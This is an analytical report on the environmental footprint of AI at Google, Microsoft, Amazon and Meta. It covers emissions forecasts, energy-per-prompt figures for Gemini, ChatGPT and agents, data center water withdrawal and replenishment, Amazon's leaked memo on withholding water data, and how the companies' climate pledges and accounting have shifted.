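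Bricola forecasts that the five companies will emit 215 million tonnes in 2026, 57% more than in 2025. After certificates and similar purchases, the total would be 140 million tonnes, up from 87 million. Alphabet and Amazon Web Services would emit the most, at just over 53 million tonnes each before certificates. Bricola's range for each company depends partly on whether it had confirmed spending or only the company's guidance.

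The main advantage of this method is speed, since sustainability reports arrive five to nine months after annual financial results. Its main weakness is the assumption that each dollar of capital spending will keep producing the same amount of emissions. The shift toward fewer, more expensive chips that Smith and colleagues found could change that ratio, as could higher construction or land prices. Capital spending can also exclude rented data centers.

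For Alphabet, the forecast implies a 70% rise from the 31.2 million tonnes in Google's accounts for 2025 (with location-based Scope 2), if Bricola counts the same emissions. That would be a very steep increase, and the method has no track record yet, so the figure is best treated as tentative until it can be checked against the companies' reports on 2026.

### Checking the estimates against company totals

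Meta publishes the electricity use of each data center. De Vries-Gao multiplied the 2023 figures for 13 US sites by the carbon intensity of their local grids and got 3.7 million tonnes of emissions, or 71% of the location-based total that Meta reported for the whole company that year. The same sites used 69% of Meta's electricity. The closeness of the two percentages supports Meta's conversion of electricity into emissions, but it does not test the electricity figures, which came from Meta.

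Google publishes water use by site but not electricity use. De Vries-Gao estimated electricity from water, assuming that every Google data center used the same amount of water per kilowatt-hour, and calculated emissions of 7.2 million tonnes for the US sites in 2023. Google had reported 6.9 million for North America. The agreement is encouraging but partly lucky, because the assumption fails badly at individual sites. For Storey County, Nevada, it gives an average draw of about 91 kilowatts, far too little for a large data center. The method underestimates electricity use at sites that use little water for cooling, so the total is right only if overestimates elsewhere offset these errors.

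Neither comparison gives reason to think that Meta or Google understated its location-based emissions. But both cover all of a company's computing, and no similar test exists for AI alone. De Vries-Gao checked the disclosures of 11 companies as of October 2025 and found no AI-specific figure for electricity, emissions or water at any of them. Amazon did not even publish its total electricity use. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, published no environmental reports.

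A company's total electricity use at least sets an upper limit on what its AI used. Eight of the 11 companies reported both electricity and location-based emissions, and together they used 97.8 terawatt-hours for all their operations, mostly in 2024. De Vries-Gao's figure for AI worldwide at the end of that year works out to 82 terawatt-hours annually. That would leave the eight companies little electricity for anything else if they ran all the world's AI, but Amazon, CoreWeave and many others also run some of it, and outsiders don't know how much. The data are too coarse to show whether 82 terawatt-hours is too high.

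### What Google measured for a Gemini prompt

In August 2025, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues published *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, the first detailed measurement by a large AI provider of its own service. They found that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, about as much as nine seconds of television. The prompt also caused 0.03 grams of emissions and consumed 0.26 milliliters of water.

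Google's energy figure covers more than most earlier studies. AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, the processors and memory beside them 0.06, idle machines kept in reserve 0.02, and cooling and other overhead 0.02. Counting only the chips in Google's most efficient data centers would have given 0.10. To its credit, Google did not report this much lower number as its figure, though it could have defended it by pointing to other studies. The figure leaves out training, users' own devices and the networks outside the data center.

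Elsworth and colleagues chose a median because a few prompts use far more energy than the rest and would pull up an average. They calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind the app, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. Their figure is therefore not the median of individual prompts.

Suppose that out of 100 prompts, a small model handles 60 at 0.2 watt-hours each, a medium one handles 30 at 1 watt-hour each, and a large one handles 10 at 10 watt-hours each. The reported figure, a median, would be 0.2 watt-hours, because the small model handles more than half the prompts. The average would be 1.42 watt-hours, about seven times as high. Calculating total energy use from the number of prompts requires the average, which the paper does not give.

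This method also complicates Google's claim that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Suppose the small and medium models in the example had each handled 45 prompts the year before. The median prompt would then have gone to the medium model and used 1 watt-hour. Moving 15 prompts from the medium model to the small one would cut the reported figure by 80% but total energy use by only 8%. Elsworth and colleagues attribute most of the 33-fold drop to improvements in the models, and they list smaller models among the likely causes. The change in Google's total energy use for the app is unknown.

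The paper calculates emissions using the market-based method. Google's electricity in 2024 had a market-based intensity of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour and a location-based intensity of 345. Using the location-based intensity would raise the emissions of a median prompt from the headline figure of 0.03 grams to about 0.09. The paper prints both intensities, so readers can redo the calculation. The water figure includes cooling at the data center but not the water that power plants use to generate the electricity.

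In 2026, Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, a web page that otherwise reports mostly on 2025, still repeated the 33-fold drop and the comparison with television. Google notes in a footnote that the analysis covers a single point in time, that energy per prompt may change, and that nobody has independently verified the estimates. Ernst & Young's review of the company's annual emissions therefore gives no assurance about the figure users are most likely to remember.

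### ChatGPT and Mistral

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the best-known figure for ChatGPT's energy use in his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. The post does not explain what counts as a query, which equipment the figure covers or how OpenAI calculated it. The figure is plausible for a short answer, since outside estimates are similar, but it cannot be checked. It also cannot be compared directly with Google's figure, which is a median rather than an average.

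A month later, the French AI company Mistral published a broader study, *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025). According to the study, a 400-token answer from Mistral's assistant causes 1.14 grams of emissions, where a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Training the model behind the assistant, Mistral Large 2, and running it for 18 months caused 20,400 tonnes. Mistral worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency, and two other consultancies reviewed the study.

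Mistral's emissions figure per answer is 38 times Google's. Much of the gap comes from accounting, because Mistral used location-based emissions, and the ratio falls to about 12 when Google's figure is also location-based. The rest could reflect a larger model, longer answers, dirtier grids or less efficient servers, but the published figures aren't detailed enough to separate these causes. Mistral calls its study a first approximation and notes that there is no reliable inventory of emissions from making AI chips. Still, it included training, which Google and Altman left out, and chose the less flattering method for electricity.

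### Open models, long reasoning and agents

Researchers can measure openly available models on their own machines. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026) reports that a small Llama model running on a single Nvidia chip used an average of 0.245 watt-hours, excluding cooling, for each of 10,000 replies to a "thank you" message. That is almost the same as Google's figure for a median prompt. The similarity doesn't discredit Google's figure, because a commercial service can process many requests on the same chips at once, which cuts the energy for each. Elsworth and colleagues point out that two earlier measurements of the same larger Llama model differed by a factor of six, mainly because of such differences in setup and in what the researchers counted.

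Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which takes more energy than a short chat because every extra token uses energy. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) compares the same model with and without this reasoning on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. With reasoning, the model wrote 75% more tokens at nearly the same energy per token, so energy per problem rose from about 50 to 87 watt-hours. In *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026), a small model that reasons by default used about ten times as much energy per prompt as similar models. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) relies on an outside estimate of 33.8 watt-hours for a long prompt to GPT-5 with high reasoning, roughly 100 times the average Altman gave.

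AI agents, which carry out a task through many calls to a model, use even more energy. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to cover the same equipment. The typical values are 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer, 4.7 for a reasoning answer and 150 for a task given to a coding agent. The chat value is fairly reliable, although it draws partly on the companies' own figures. The reasoning value is much less reliable because nine of the ten estimates behind it come from a single modeling study.

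Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) show in *Re-Reading Is Not Free* how uncertain energy estimates for AI agents are. They analyzed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between June and August 2026. The records contained nearly a billion tokens, and 95% of them were earlier text the model reread from stored results. EcoLogits, a widely used calculator that counts only the tokens a model writes, gives about 10 kilowatt-hours for the whole period. The researchers' own method, which also includes the energy used for rereading, gives about 250 kilowatt-hours. Nobody has checked either method against measured electricity use for conversations this long.

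| Task | Watt-hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | Measured by Google (Elsworth and colleagues) |
| Average ChatGPT query | 0.34 | Stated without a method (Altman) |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 (range 1.1–34) | Median of ten estimates (Bahi) |
| Competition math problem, with reasoning | 87 | Measured on Nvidia chips (*Where Does the Energy Go?*) |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 | Published estimates (Bahi) |
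| One request and its follow-up work in Claude Code | 13 or 330 | Two models of the same records (Vartziotis and colleagues) |

The engineer's ten weeks used as much electricity as 42,000 median Gemini prompts by the lower estimate, or a million by the higher one.

### Why the total can rise while the prompt figure falls

A billion Gemini prompts a day at 0.24 watt-hours each would use about 0.09 terawatt-hours a year, less than 0.3% of the 32.1 terawatt-hours of electricity Google used in 2024. Even ten billion a day would account for less than 3%. Readers can infer very little about Google's total from the median prompt, because the total also includes training, AI in other products, cloud customers' work, ordinary computing and the energy-intensive prompts that a median leaves out.

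A company's total energy use depends more on its mix of tasks than on the energy a typical task uses. Suppose a company handles 99 chats a day at 0.3 watt-hours each and one agent task at 150 watt-hours, for a total of about 180. A year later, it has halved the energy per chat but handles 198 chats and ten agent tasks a day, with each agent task still using 150 watt-hours. The median request now uses 0.15 watt-hours instead of 0.3, but the daily total has risen to about 1,530, more than eight times what it was.

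Bahi offers a simple way to apply this to a large population. If a billion people each use a given number of watt-hours a day, dividing that number by 24 gives the average demand in gigawatts. Ten short chats per person use 3.4 watt-hours a day, which works out to 0.14 gigawatts. Adding one daily agent task per person raises that to 6.4 gigawatts, or 56 terawatt-hours a year, more than the total that Google or Microsoft reported using in its latest figures. Few people use agents that heavily now, but the calculation shows that a change in habits could quickly outweigh gains in efficiency.

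Google's own accounts fit this pattern, with its location-based emissions from electricity rising 34% between 2024 and 2025, after the steep drop in energy per median prompt. Both numbers can be correct, but to connect them a reader would need the average energy per prompt and the number of prompts. Google has published neither, although Elsworth and colleagues had to count the prompts to calculate energy per prompt.

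## How data center water use is reported

Data centers use water mainly for cooling. In a cooling tower, part of the water evaporates and carries heat away, and the operator drains the rest once minerals build up. Withdrawal is all the water a site takes from a utility, river or well. Discharge is the part it returns, usually to a sewer. Consumption is withdrawal minus discharge, and most of it is evaporation.

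In 2025 Google withdrew 14,689 million gallons of water, discharged 3,820 million and consumed 10,869 million, according to the schedule that Ernst & Young reviewed. Consumption grew 34% in a year and was more than double its 2021 level, as Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports. Microsoft reports in megaliters (millions of liters). In fiscal year 2025 it withdrew 13,266 megaliters (about 3,500 million gallons), discharged 5,096 and consumed 8,170 (about 2,160 million gallons).

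Google therefore withdrew about four times as much water as Microsoft while using only 18% more electricity. Cooling equipment probably explains much of the difference. *Inside Microsoft's two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth*, by Microsoft executives Priest and Solomon, says a data center with cooling towers needs 750 to 1,150 megaliters of water a year. One cooled by outside air needs 0 to 300, and one that recirculates liquid in a closed loop needs none for cooling. Priest and Solomon describe about 90% of the data centers Microsoft owns as low- or zero-water designs.

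Consumption is the better measure of what a river basin loses, while withdrawal matters more to a town whose pumps and treatment plant are near their limit. Consumption is also less certain, because most of Microsoft's sites have no discharge meters and the company estimates their consumption. For ordinary wastewater at unmetered sites, Google assumes by default that 90% of the water taken in is discharged. Its figures for its data center in Storey County, Nevada, are 66.7 million gallons withdrawn and 60.0 million discharged, almost exactly 90%, so the discharge figure may well come from that default instead of a meter.

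| Firm | Latest total withdrawn | Water use by location | Water used by power plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 14.7 billion gallons (2025) | Yes, for most data centers | Not reported |
| Microsoft | 3.5 billion gallons (FY2025) | Owned data centers only, since 2026 | Not reported |
| Amazon | 2.5 billion gallons (2025, cloud division only) | Not reported | Not reported |
| Meta | Published yearly | Yes | Reported |

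The companies' water totals cover different sites. Google counts its offices and the data centers it owns or leases in full. It leaves out water used at buildings it shares with other tenants, although its electricity figure includes its computers there. Microsoft counts owned and leased sites of every kind. Amazon's total covers its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and excludes its warehouses and grocery business.

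### Water used at power plants

Those totals include only direct water, which the company uses on its own sites. Gas, coal and nuclear plants also need water for cooling, and the water they use to supply a data center with power is its indirect water. Fengqi You, a systems engineer at Cornell University, calculated that power generation roughly triples a data center's water use. The estimate appears in a New York Times article, *In the AI era, Microsoft expects water use to soar*, which the Oman Observer carried in early 2026.

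Most water reports omit indirect water use, just as an emissions inventory limited to Scope 1 omits indirect emissions. De Vries-Gao's study of AI's footprint found that only Meta reported its indirect water consumption, according to Latitude Media's *Amazon finally reports its annual water use at data centers*.

Leaving out indirect water can make a new cooling system appear to save more water than it does. Suppose a data center consumes 1,000 megaliters on site, and the power plants that supply it consume another 2,000 to generate its electricity. The owner switches to a cooling system that evaporates no water but raises the site's electricity use by 10%. Reported consumption falls from 1,000 megaliters to zero, while total consumption falls from 3,000 to 2,200. The switch saves 800 megaliters, but the company reports saving 1,000. If the site had consumed only 100 megaliters before the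 switch, total consumption would have risen from 2,100 to 2,200, and the company would still have reported a saving.

Amazon reports using 0.12 liters of water per kilowatt-hour used by its computers and compares this with an industry average of 0.84. A note to Amazon's *Water stewardship* explains that the company derived that average itself. It took de Vries-Gao's estimate of 0.56 liters consumed and assumed that operators drain a third of the water they withdraw, which raises the figure to 0.84. The adjustment is reasonable because Amazon's own figure measures withdrawal, but the company's claim to be seven times better than the industry depends on it. Amazon gets its low figure by cooling with outside air for most of the year. Latitude Media notes that air cooling takes more energy than evaporative cooling.

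Amazon had not published its electricity use when de Vries-Gao checked, but it can be estimated from the company's two water figures. Dividing 2.5 billion gallons by 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour gives about 79 terawatt-hours for AWS's computers in 2025, nearly as much as Google and Microsoft used together. This assumes that the two figures, both rounded, cover the same data centers.

### Microsoft's restated figures

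Microsoft's *2025 Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2025) showed water withdrawals falling 20% between fiscal years 2023 and 2024, but the 2026 edition shows them rising 20% between the same two years.

| Fiscal year | Withdrawal, 2025 edition (megaliters) | Withdrawal, 2026 edition (megaliters) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7,936 | 6,794 |
| 2021 | 8,068 | 7,747 |
| 2022 | 10,706 | 8,698 |
| 2023 | 12,951 | 9,666 |
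| 2024 | 10,377 | 11,590 |
| 2025 | – | 13,266 |

Two corrections produced the reversal. In 2024 Microsoft had adopted a new way of estimating water use at data centers without complete records, but it applied the method to that year only, as it warned readers in a footnote. The apparent fall therefore compared figures calculated with different methods. In the 2026 edition Microsoft applied the new method to every year, which lowered the figures for earlier years. It also added "previously unreported water volumes" found through improved data collection. The 2024 figure already used the new method, so its 12% upward revision should come mostly from the newly found water and from adding the games company Activision Blizzard.

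Microsoft's 2024 total for water withdrawals is the nearest thing to a false figure in the companies' accounts so far. It was too low by Microsoft's own method, although Deloitte had reviewed it. Nothing suggests that Microsoft understated it on purpose, and the company published a correction that made its record look worse. The correction raised the reported growth in withdrawals from 2020 to 2024 from 31% to 71%. But the footnote doesn't give the amount of unreported water or the sites that used it, and a reader without both editions would not know that a reported fall had become a rise.

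### Water use by location

Google reports water use for 40 named data center locations. Four of them (Council Bluffs in Iowa, Mayes County in Oklahoma, New Albany in Ohio and Berkeley County in South Carolina) accounted for 38% of its data centers' water withdrawals. The Dalles, Oregon, where Google's water records were once the subject of a legal fight, now has its own line, with 654.3 million gallons withdrawn and 469.0 million consumed. Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* calls the company "unusually transparent" about water at individual sites. The list is incomplete, since about 1,020 million gallons of withdrawals appear under "other data center locations".

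Microsoft published its first table of water use by site in July 2026, months after the New York Times pointed out that the company gave no location data. The table also lists electricity use, which Google doesn't publish by site, so readers can see how much water use per kilowatt-hour depends on location and cooling system. Microsoft's data centers in Quincy, Washington, withdrew 0.94 liters per kilowatt-hour, nearly 70 times the 0.014 liters withdrawn in Dublin. About 74% of Quincy's water was recycled or otherwise unfit for drinking, so the burden on the town was smaller than the 0.94 figure implies.

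The table's main limit is that it covers only data centers Microsoft owns. Its 29 locations withdrew about 4,717 megaliters, 36% of the company's total. In Asia, the listed locations account for 14% of the company's withdrawals. The table has no entry for India, where Microsoft's internal forecast for the city of Pune alone was 1,000 megaliters in 2026. Deloitte did not review the table, though Ernst & Young reviewed Google's.

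Half of Microsoft's withdrawals, 6,659 megaliters, came from areas of high or extremely high water stress, where demand is high relative to the usable supply. Google reports that 87% of its freshwater withdrawal came from sources at low or medium risk of depletion, which leaves 13% at high risk. The two companies use different risk measures, and Google's figure excludes water that isn't fresh. But Google withdraws much more water in total, so its 13% could be as much as 7,200 megaliters, and the two companies may take similar volumes from stressed or high-risk sources.

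### "Water positive" and replenishment

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all aim to be "water positive" by 2030, meaning that they would return more water to rivers, aquifers and public supplies than they use. Typical projects restore wetlands, repair leaking pipes or help farms irrigate with less water. Each company estimates how much water its projects save or restore and compares the total with its own use.

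The percentage of water a company replenishes depends on which measure of water use it is compared with. Brandt reports that Google replenished about 7.7 billion gallons in 2025, or 78% of its freshwater consumption. That percentage implies freshwater consumption of about 9.9 billion gallons, while Google's total consumption was 10.9 billion. The replenished water equals 71% of total consumption and 52% of withdrawal, the measure Microsoft uses for its own goal.

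Counting only fresh water is defensible, since recycled wastewater spares the drinking supply, and Google openly states the denominator behind its 78%. But that figure can mislead readers who compare it with another company's percentage. Microsoft uses a stricter measure, and Priest and Solomon say the company met it in fiscal year 2025 by replenishing more water than it withdrew worldwide.

Amazon's progress is harder to follow because the published figures differ. Amazon says AWS is 75% of the way to water positive, while Latitude Media reports that the company returned two-thirds of the water it withdrew. AWS also says that projects active at the end of 2025 returned 9.4 billion liters (about 2.5 billion gallons), which nearly equals the year's withdrawals. The 9.4 billion liters may be a yearly rate for projects running in December, while the other figures count water returned during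 the year.

A worldwide total also lets water restored in one basin make up for water taken from another, even though a restored wetland in Iowa does nothing for a falling aquifer in Arizona. A tonne of carbon dioxide avoided in Spain does offset a tonne emitted in Iowa, because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere. Microsoft's new table lets readers compare the water restored and the water taken in each place.

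| Location | Withdrawn, FY2025 (megaliters) | Replenished, FY2025 (megaliters) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, Arizona | 981 | 2,675 |
| Querétaro, Mexico | 19 | 1,119 |
| Quincy, Washington | 1,292 | 833 |
| Des Moines, Iowa | 264 | 122 |
| Boydton, Virginia | 362 | None yet |

Microsoft replenished almost 60 times as much water in Querétaro as its own data center there withdrew, compared with about two-thirds in Quincy. The surplus in Mexico adds to the worldwide total but doesn't replace water in Quincy. Microsoft does direct projects to dry places such as Phoenix, which is better than buying the cheapest water anywhere, and it argues that not every location needs replenishment. But the withdrawal column leaves out leased data centers, so the surplus in Phoenix may be smaller than it looks. Replenishment in the full table totals 6,247 megaliters, so more than half of the water counted in Microsoft's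 worldwide claim must have gone to places the table doesn't show.

Google aims to replenish 120% of the fresh water it consumes "on average" across its sites, so it too could meet its target with some sites far below 100%. It had 165 replenishment projects in 97 watersheds in 2025 and expects them to return more than 19 billion gallons a year by 2030. If Google's consumption kept growing at its 2025 rate, it would pass 19 billion gallons a year in 2027.

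Tyler Farrow of the Alliance for Water Stewardship, which sets standards for water use, told the investigative outlet SourceMaterial that replenishment doesn't cancel a company's own footprint and that "water positive" is a misleading term.

### The leaked Amazon memo

Until June 2026, Amazon did not publish the total water use of its data centers. SourceMaterial's *Amazon strategised about keeping water use secret* (2025) showed that the omission was deliberate. Working with the Guardian, SourceMaterial obtained an internal memo from October 2022, one month before AWS announced its water positive goal.

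The memo projected that AWS's data centers would use 7.7 billion gallons of direct water a year by 2030, which savings could cut to 4.9 billion. Amazon as a whole withdrew about 10.5 billion gallons in 2021. The memo called publishing the data "a one-way door" and advised it only if the lack of data undermined the program or regulators required it. It also recommended leaving indirect water out of the goal, because including it would have doubled the campaign's size and budget and there was "no focus from customers or media" on the subject. It included drafts of feared headlines, one of which said Amazon was hiding its water use behind AWS.

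Shaolei Ren, who studies data centers' water use at the University of California, Riverside, told SourceMaterial that environmental scientists normally count both direct and indirect water. Amazon's spokeswoman, Margaret Callahan, called the memo "obsolete" and its models "preliminary and unvetted", but declined to say which parts were out of date or to give other figures. She said that other companies leave out indirect water too, which was true of Google and Microsoft but not of Meta.

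According to the memo, AWS planned to spend $109 million on replenishment projects that the authors called "offsets", but it would have spent about half of that anyway to satisfy regulators or secure water for its own sites. This raises doubt about how much the projects add. Microsoft's old spot certificates raised the same doubt. Callahan replied that the replenishment spending is voluntary.

Eight months after the leak, AWS published its total water use of 2.5 billion gallons. In Trellis' *Behind Amazon's industry-leading water efficiency score*, Brandon Oyer, who runs power and water for AWS in the Americas, says that communities want more transparency, though he still considers efficiency the better metric. The total is about half of what Amazon hoped to use in 2030 after savings, according to the memo. This somewhat supports Amazon's claim that the projections were out of date. Amazon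 had also been withholding a number that compares well with its rivals' totals.

Outsiders usually have to guess why a figure is missing. This memo records the reason, which was fear of bad publicity. One memo does not prove that every executive agreed, but Amazon followed its advice for more than three years. It is therefore much stronger evidence of the company's attitude to disclosure than a flattering choice of denominator.

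### Small nationally, large locally

The companies' best defense is that their water use is small. Landon Marston of Virginia Tech estimated that data centers accounted for about 0.04% of US water use in 2024, compared with 37% for agriculture and 41% for energy generation. Berkeley Lab estimated that US data centers directly consumed 17 billion gallons in 2023 and could be consuming nearly 33 billion a year by 2028. Latitude Media calculates that the higher figure is about 1% of the water Americans use on their lawns.

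The 0.04% seems to cover only direct water use, since Marston counts power plants separately. Tripling it, as the calculation by You suggests, gives 0.12%, which is still tiny. Farms are a better place to start for anyone worried about the country's water as a whole.

Conrad Reddick, a utility commissioner in Illinois, told other regulators that a data center's tiny share of the world's water use "doesn't really matter" if the center needs more water than the area can supply. A town with one aquifer needs a forecast of water use before it approves a data center, but companies mostly publish figures after one has opened.

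The companies do have internal forecasts. The New York Times obtained Microsoft forecasts that its data centers would use 28 billion liters of water in 2030, up from 10.4 billion in 2024. After the newspaper asked about them, Microsoft said its new projections totaled about 18 billion. The Oman Observer article lists several of the local changes.

| Location | Original forecast for 2030 (million liters) | Revised forecast for 2030 (million liters) |
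|---|---|---|
| Phoenix area | 3,300 | 2,000 |
| Near Jakarta, Indonesia | 1,900 | 664 |
| Pune, India | 1,900 | 237 |

Microsoft attributed the lower total to new data center designs and better information from its landlords, and the Phoenix reduction to running the sites at higher temperatures. These reasons are plausible, but the company did not explain the drop near Jakarta and declined to explain the one in Pune, where the forecast fell by 88%. The new total also excludes more than $50 billion in data center deals that Microsoft signed in 2025.

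## Climate pledges and how they were revised

Like Microsoft's water forecasts, the companies' climate pledges depended on assumptions about growth. All four made their pledges between 2019 and 2021, before the race to build AI data centers. Amazon promised net-zero emissions by 2040, and Meta and Google by 2030. Net zero means cutting emissions and balancing the rest with removals or credits. Google also promised "24/7" carbon-free energy, which means matching its electricity use every hour with carbon-free power from the same grid. Microsoft promised to be carbon negative by 2030, which means removing more carbon dioxide than it emits.

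Emissions have since risen at all four.

| Firm | Original pledge | Status in December 2026 | Emissions since the baseline year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Carbon negative by 2030 | Kept | Up 58% by its own criteria, 62% by the GHG Protocol (FY2020 to FY2025) |
| Google | Net zero and 24/7 carbon-free energy by 2030 | Kept, but described as "intentionally aspirational" | Up 81% in the total it counts toward the goal (2019 to 2025) |
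| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | Kept, with a new carbon-intensity target for 2030 | Up 58% (2019 to 2025) |
| Meta | Net zero by 2030 | Timeline under re-evaluation | Scope 3 up more than 105% (2021 to 2025) |

The percentages show how far the companies are from their goals, but they can't be used to rank the companies, because the baseline years differ and each company decides which emissions count. Google's net-zero goal includes halving its 2019 emissions by 2030. The emissions it counts under that goal are now about 14.5 million tonnes a year, so it would need to cut them by about 72% in five years, to 4 million tonnes. Its Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2 emissions alone would make up nearly three-quarters of that 4 million.

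Meta has a supporting goal of returning its Scope 3 emissions to their 2021 level by the end of 2031, which would mean cutting them by about half. If it succeeded, it would still have to balance roughly 6 million tonnes a year with removals or credits to reach net zero. Microsoft would have to remove more than 20 million tonnes in 2030 if its emissions stayed where they are.

### Missed targets and admissions

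A critic who says a company has abandoned its climate pledge could mean that it missed the target, admitted it was off course, changed the target, or changed which emissions count toward it. These reflect differently on the company's honesty.

None of the four has missed its main climate pledge yet, because the deadlines are still years away. Some smaller targets have come due, and Google missed two of them. It aimed to use recycled or renewable material for at least half of the plastic in its consumer hardware by 2025 and reached 48%. It also aimed to keep all of its food waste out of landfills but diverted 84%, slightly less than the year before. Google had little to lose by disclosing these misses, but ESG Dive reports that it disclosed both itself and gave reasons for them.

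Google has also been fairly direct about the larger goals. In its 2026 report, it discloses the 18% rise in 2025 and the 81% rise since 2019, and acknowledges that its climate impact has grown along with AI. Brandt writes that reaching the climate goals "is getting harder" and reports the 25% rise in supply chain emissions.

But Brandt's announcement leaves out the 81% figure and the 18% rise, which Axios calls the largest annual increase Google has reported. It presents the 2% fall in operational emissions as proof that Google can "decouple" its operational growth from its carbon footprint, but that is true only of the part of the footprint that excludes suppliers.

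### Softer wording at Google

In September 2020, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that "we intend to be the first major company to operate carbon free" at every hour of the year, and warned that it would not be easy (quoted in Slashdot's *Google Deletes Net-Zero Pledge From Sustainability Website*). Five years later, Google wrote in its *2025 Environmental Report* that 24/7 carbon-free energy "isn't about any one company hitting a perfect score".

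Brandt now calls both 2030 goals "moonshots" and says Google was clear from the start that they were "intentionally aspirational". Pichai's warning partly supports this. Still, a listener in 2020 would have taken "we intend to be the first" as a plan, and calling a goal "aspirational" lets a company miss it without breaking its word.

Canada's National Observer found that Google had removed its net-zero pledge as a headline from its sustainability website in mid-2025. Notebookcheck reports that the pledge remained in the appendix of that year's environmental report and that Google said it still aimed for net zero by 2030. One forum commenter compared the old and new texts and argued that the change was smaller than it seemed.

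Google's web page edit made its pledge less visible just as the company was becoming less likely to meet it. The edit did not cancel the target, and ESG Dive still listed the 2030 goals in mid-2026.

Google's progress on carbon-free energy has nearly stopped. Carbon-free sources supplied about 64% of its electricity in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 65% in 2025. The 2024 share ranged from 12% in the Asia-Pacific region to 92% in Latin America, and Google published these regional figures even though the worldwide average alone would have looked better. Holding the share nearly steady still took effort, because Google's electricity use grew 37% in 2025 and its carbon-free supply would have had to grow by about 35%. The rest of its electricity, mostly from fossil fuels, grew by about 40%.

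### Amazon's added target and Meta's re-evaluation

Amazon has changed its main pledge the least. Trellis' *Amazon stays ‘stubborn’ on net-zero pledge* quotes Amazon's chief sustainability officer, Kara Hurst, on the need to "stay stubborn on our vision and flexible on the details". Amazon's deadline is 2040, ten years later than the others', so no one can say until then that it failed.

Amazon's new target for 2030 covers the carbon intensity of its electricity, according to Clancy. The company has also kept its old target. An intensity target limits emissions per unit of electricity or other output, so a company can meet it while its total emissions rise. Amazon has cut emissions per shipped unit by 39% since 2019, for example, while its total emissions have grown by 58%. An intensity target is a reasonable way to measure efficiency, but it can't replace a limit on total emissions.

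Of the four companies, only Meta has said publicly that it may move its deadline. Meta's *2025 Sustainability Report Executive Summary* (2025) listed net zero in 2030 simply as a goal. In June 2026, after the year in which its footprint grew 45%, the company was still citing its "ambitious goal" for 2030 when it invited proposals for emissions projects. Meta now calls its net-zero and water goals "big bets designed to guide our strategy".

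On November 19, 2026, two Meta executives, Rachel Peterson and Blair Swedeen, wrote in the introduction to the company's new sustainability report that Meta was "re-evaluating our timelines, sequencing and interim milestones", including the 2030 date for net zero. They gave no date for a decision and promised only to "share where this work lands".

Meta deserves more credit for announcing that it was re-evaluating its 2030 net-zero goal than it got in headlines about a retreat. It made the announcement under two executives' names, at the front of the report that contained the bad figures, and four years before the deadline. A company more worried about appearances could have waited until 2030 or quietly redefined net zero. But Meta weakened the disclosure by leaving the old goal on its website without saying whether anyone should still rely on it.

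Meta is clearly far behind on its Scope 3 target. Clancy writes that it is far behind on all of its emissions targets, but this is less clear for its goal of cutting Scopes 1 and 2 by 42%. Meta's market-based Scope 2 emissions are close to zero, and it reports that its operational emissions have fallen steadily since 2021. Meta could therefore meet this target even if power plants emit far more to supply it than they did in 2021.

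### Changing which emissions count

Google and Microsoft each publish two emissions totals, one that follows the GHG Protocol and a lower one that they use to track their own goals. The table gives both of Microsoft's totals in millions of tonnes, using market-based figures for Scope 2.

| Fiscal year | GHG Protocol total | Total by Microsoft's own criteria | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13.06 | 12.88 | 0.18 |
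| 2022 | 17.17 | 13.64 | 3.54 |
| 2024 | 16.69 | 16.22 | 0.48 |
| 2025 | 21.12 | 20.29 | 0.83 |

In fiscal year 2025, Microsoft's emissions totals under the GHG Protocol and under its own criteria differed by 4%. Most of the difference comes from the electricity that customers use to run Microsoft's products. That electricity accounts for 1.54 million tonnes under the GHG Protocol but 0.83 million under Microsoft's criteria, which subtract renewable electricity. Microsoft also subtracts certificates for cleaner aviation and shipping fuel. These adjustments explain why the press reported a 25% rise in Microsoft's emissions that year, when the GHG Protocol total rose by 27%.

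The choice of accounting method made a much larger difference in 2022. Under the GHG Protocol, Microsoft's emissions had grown 31% in two years, but under the company's own criteria they had grown only 6%. A reader relying on the second total would have thought emissions were roughly steady two years into the pledge. Microsoft has since revised its figures for past years, so these may not match what it published at the time. The company now discloses its favorable method about as openly as it could, with both totals on facing pages of its current fact sheet and the adjustments explained in footnotes.

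Google's exclusions are larger. Ernst & Young reviewed a full inventory of 18.8 million tonnes for 2025, but Google counts 14.5 million toward its goal, leaving out more than a fifth. Google calls the lower total its "ambition-based" footprint. To calculate it, Google excludes some food and other purchases that it considers "peripheral" to its core operations or hard to influence, and subtracts certificates for suppliers' electricity and for aviation fuel.

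Google originally promised net-zero emissions "across all of our operations and value chain". Trellis now describes its target of halving emissions as covering operations and only "certain" supply chain emissions. There is a case for excluding emissions a company can't control, since a target should guide its decisions, but the original promise gave readers no reason to expect that a fifth of the total would be excluded.

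The narrower total also changed the apparent trend. In 2024 Google reported that its 2023 emissions were 48% above the 2019 level (Axios, 2024). Its next report emphasized ambition-based emissions, which rose 11% in 2024 to 51% above the 2019 level, according to The Verge's *Google’s carbon emissions went up again as its AI push continues*. These two percentages imply that, on this measure, 2023 emissions were only about 36% above the 2019 level, not 48%. Anyone comparing the 48% and 51% in the headlines would have concluded that emissions barely rose in 2024, when they rose 11%.

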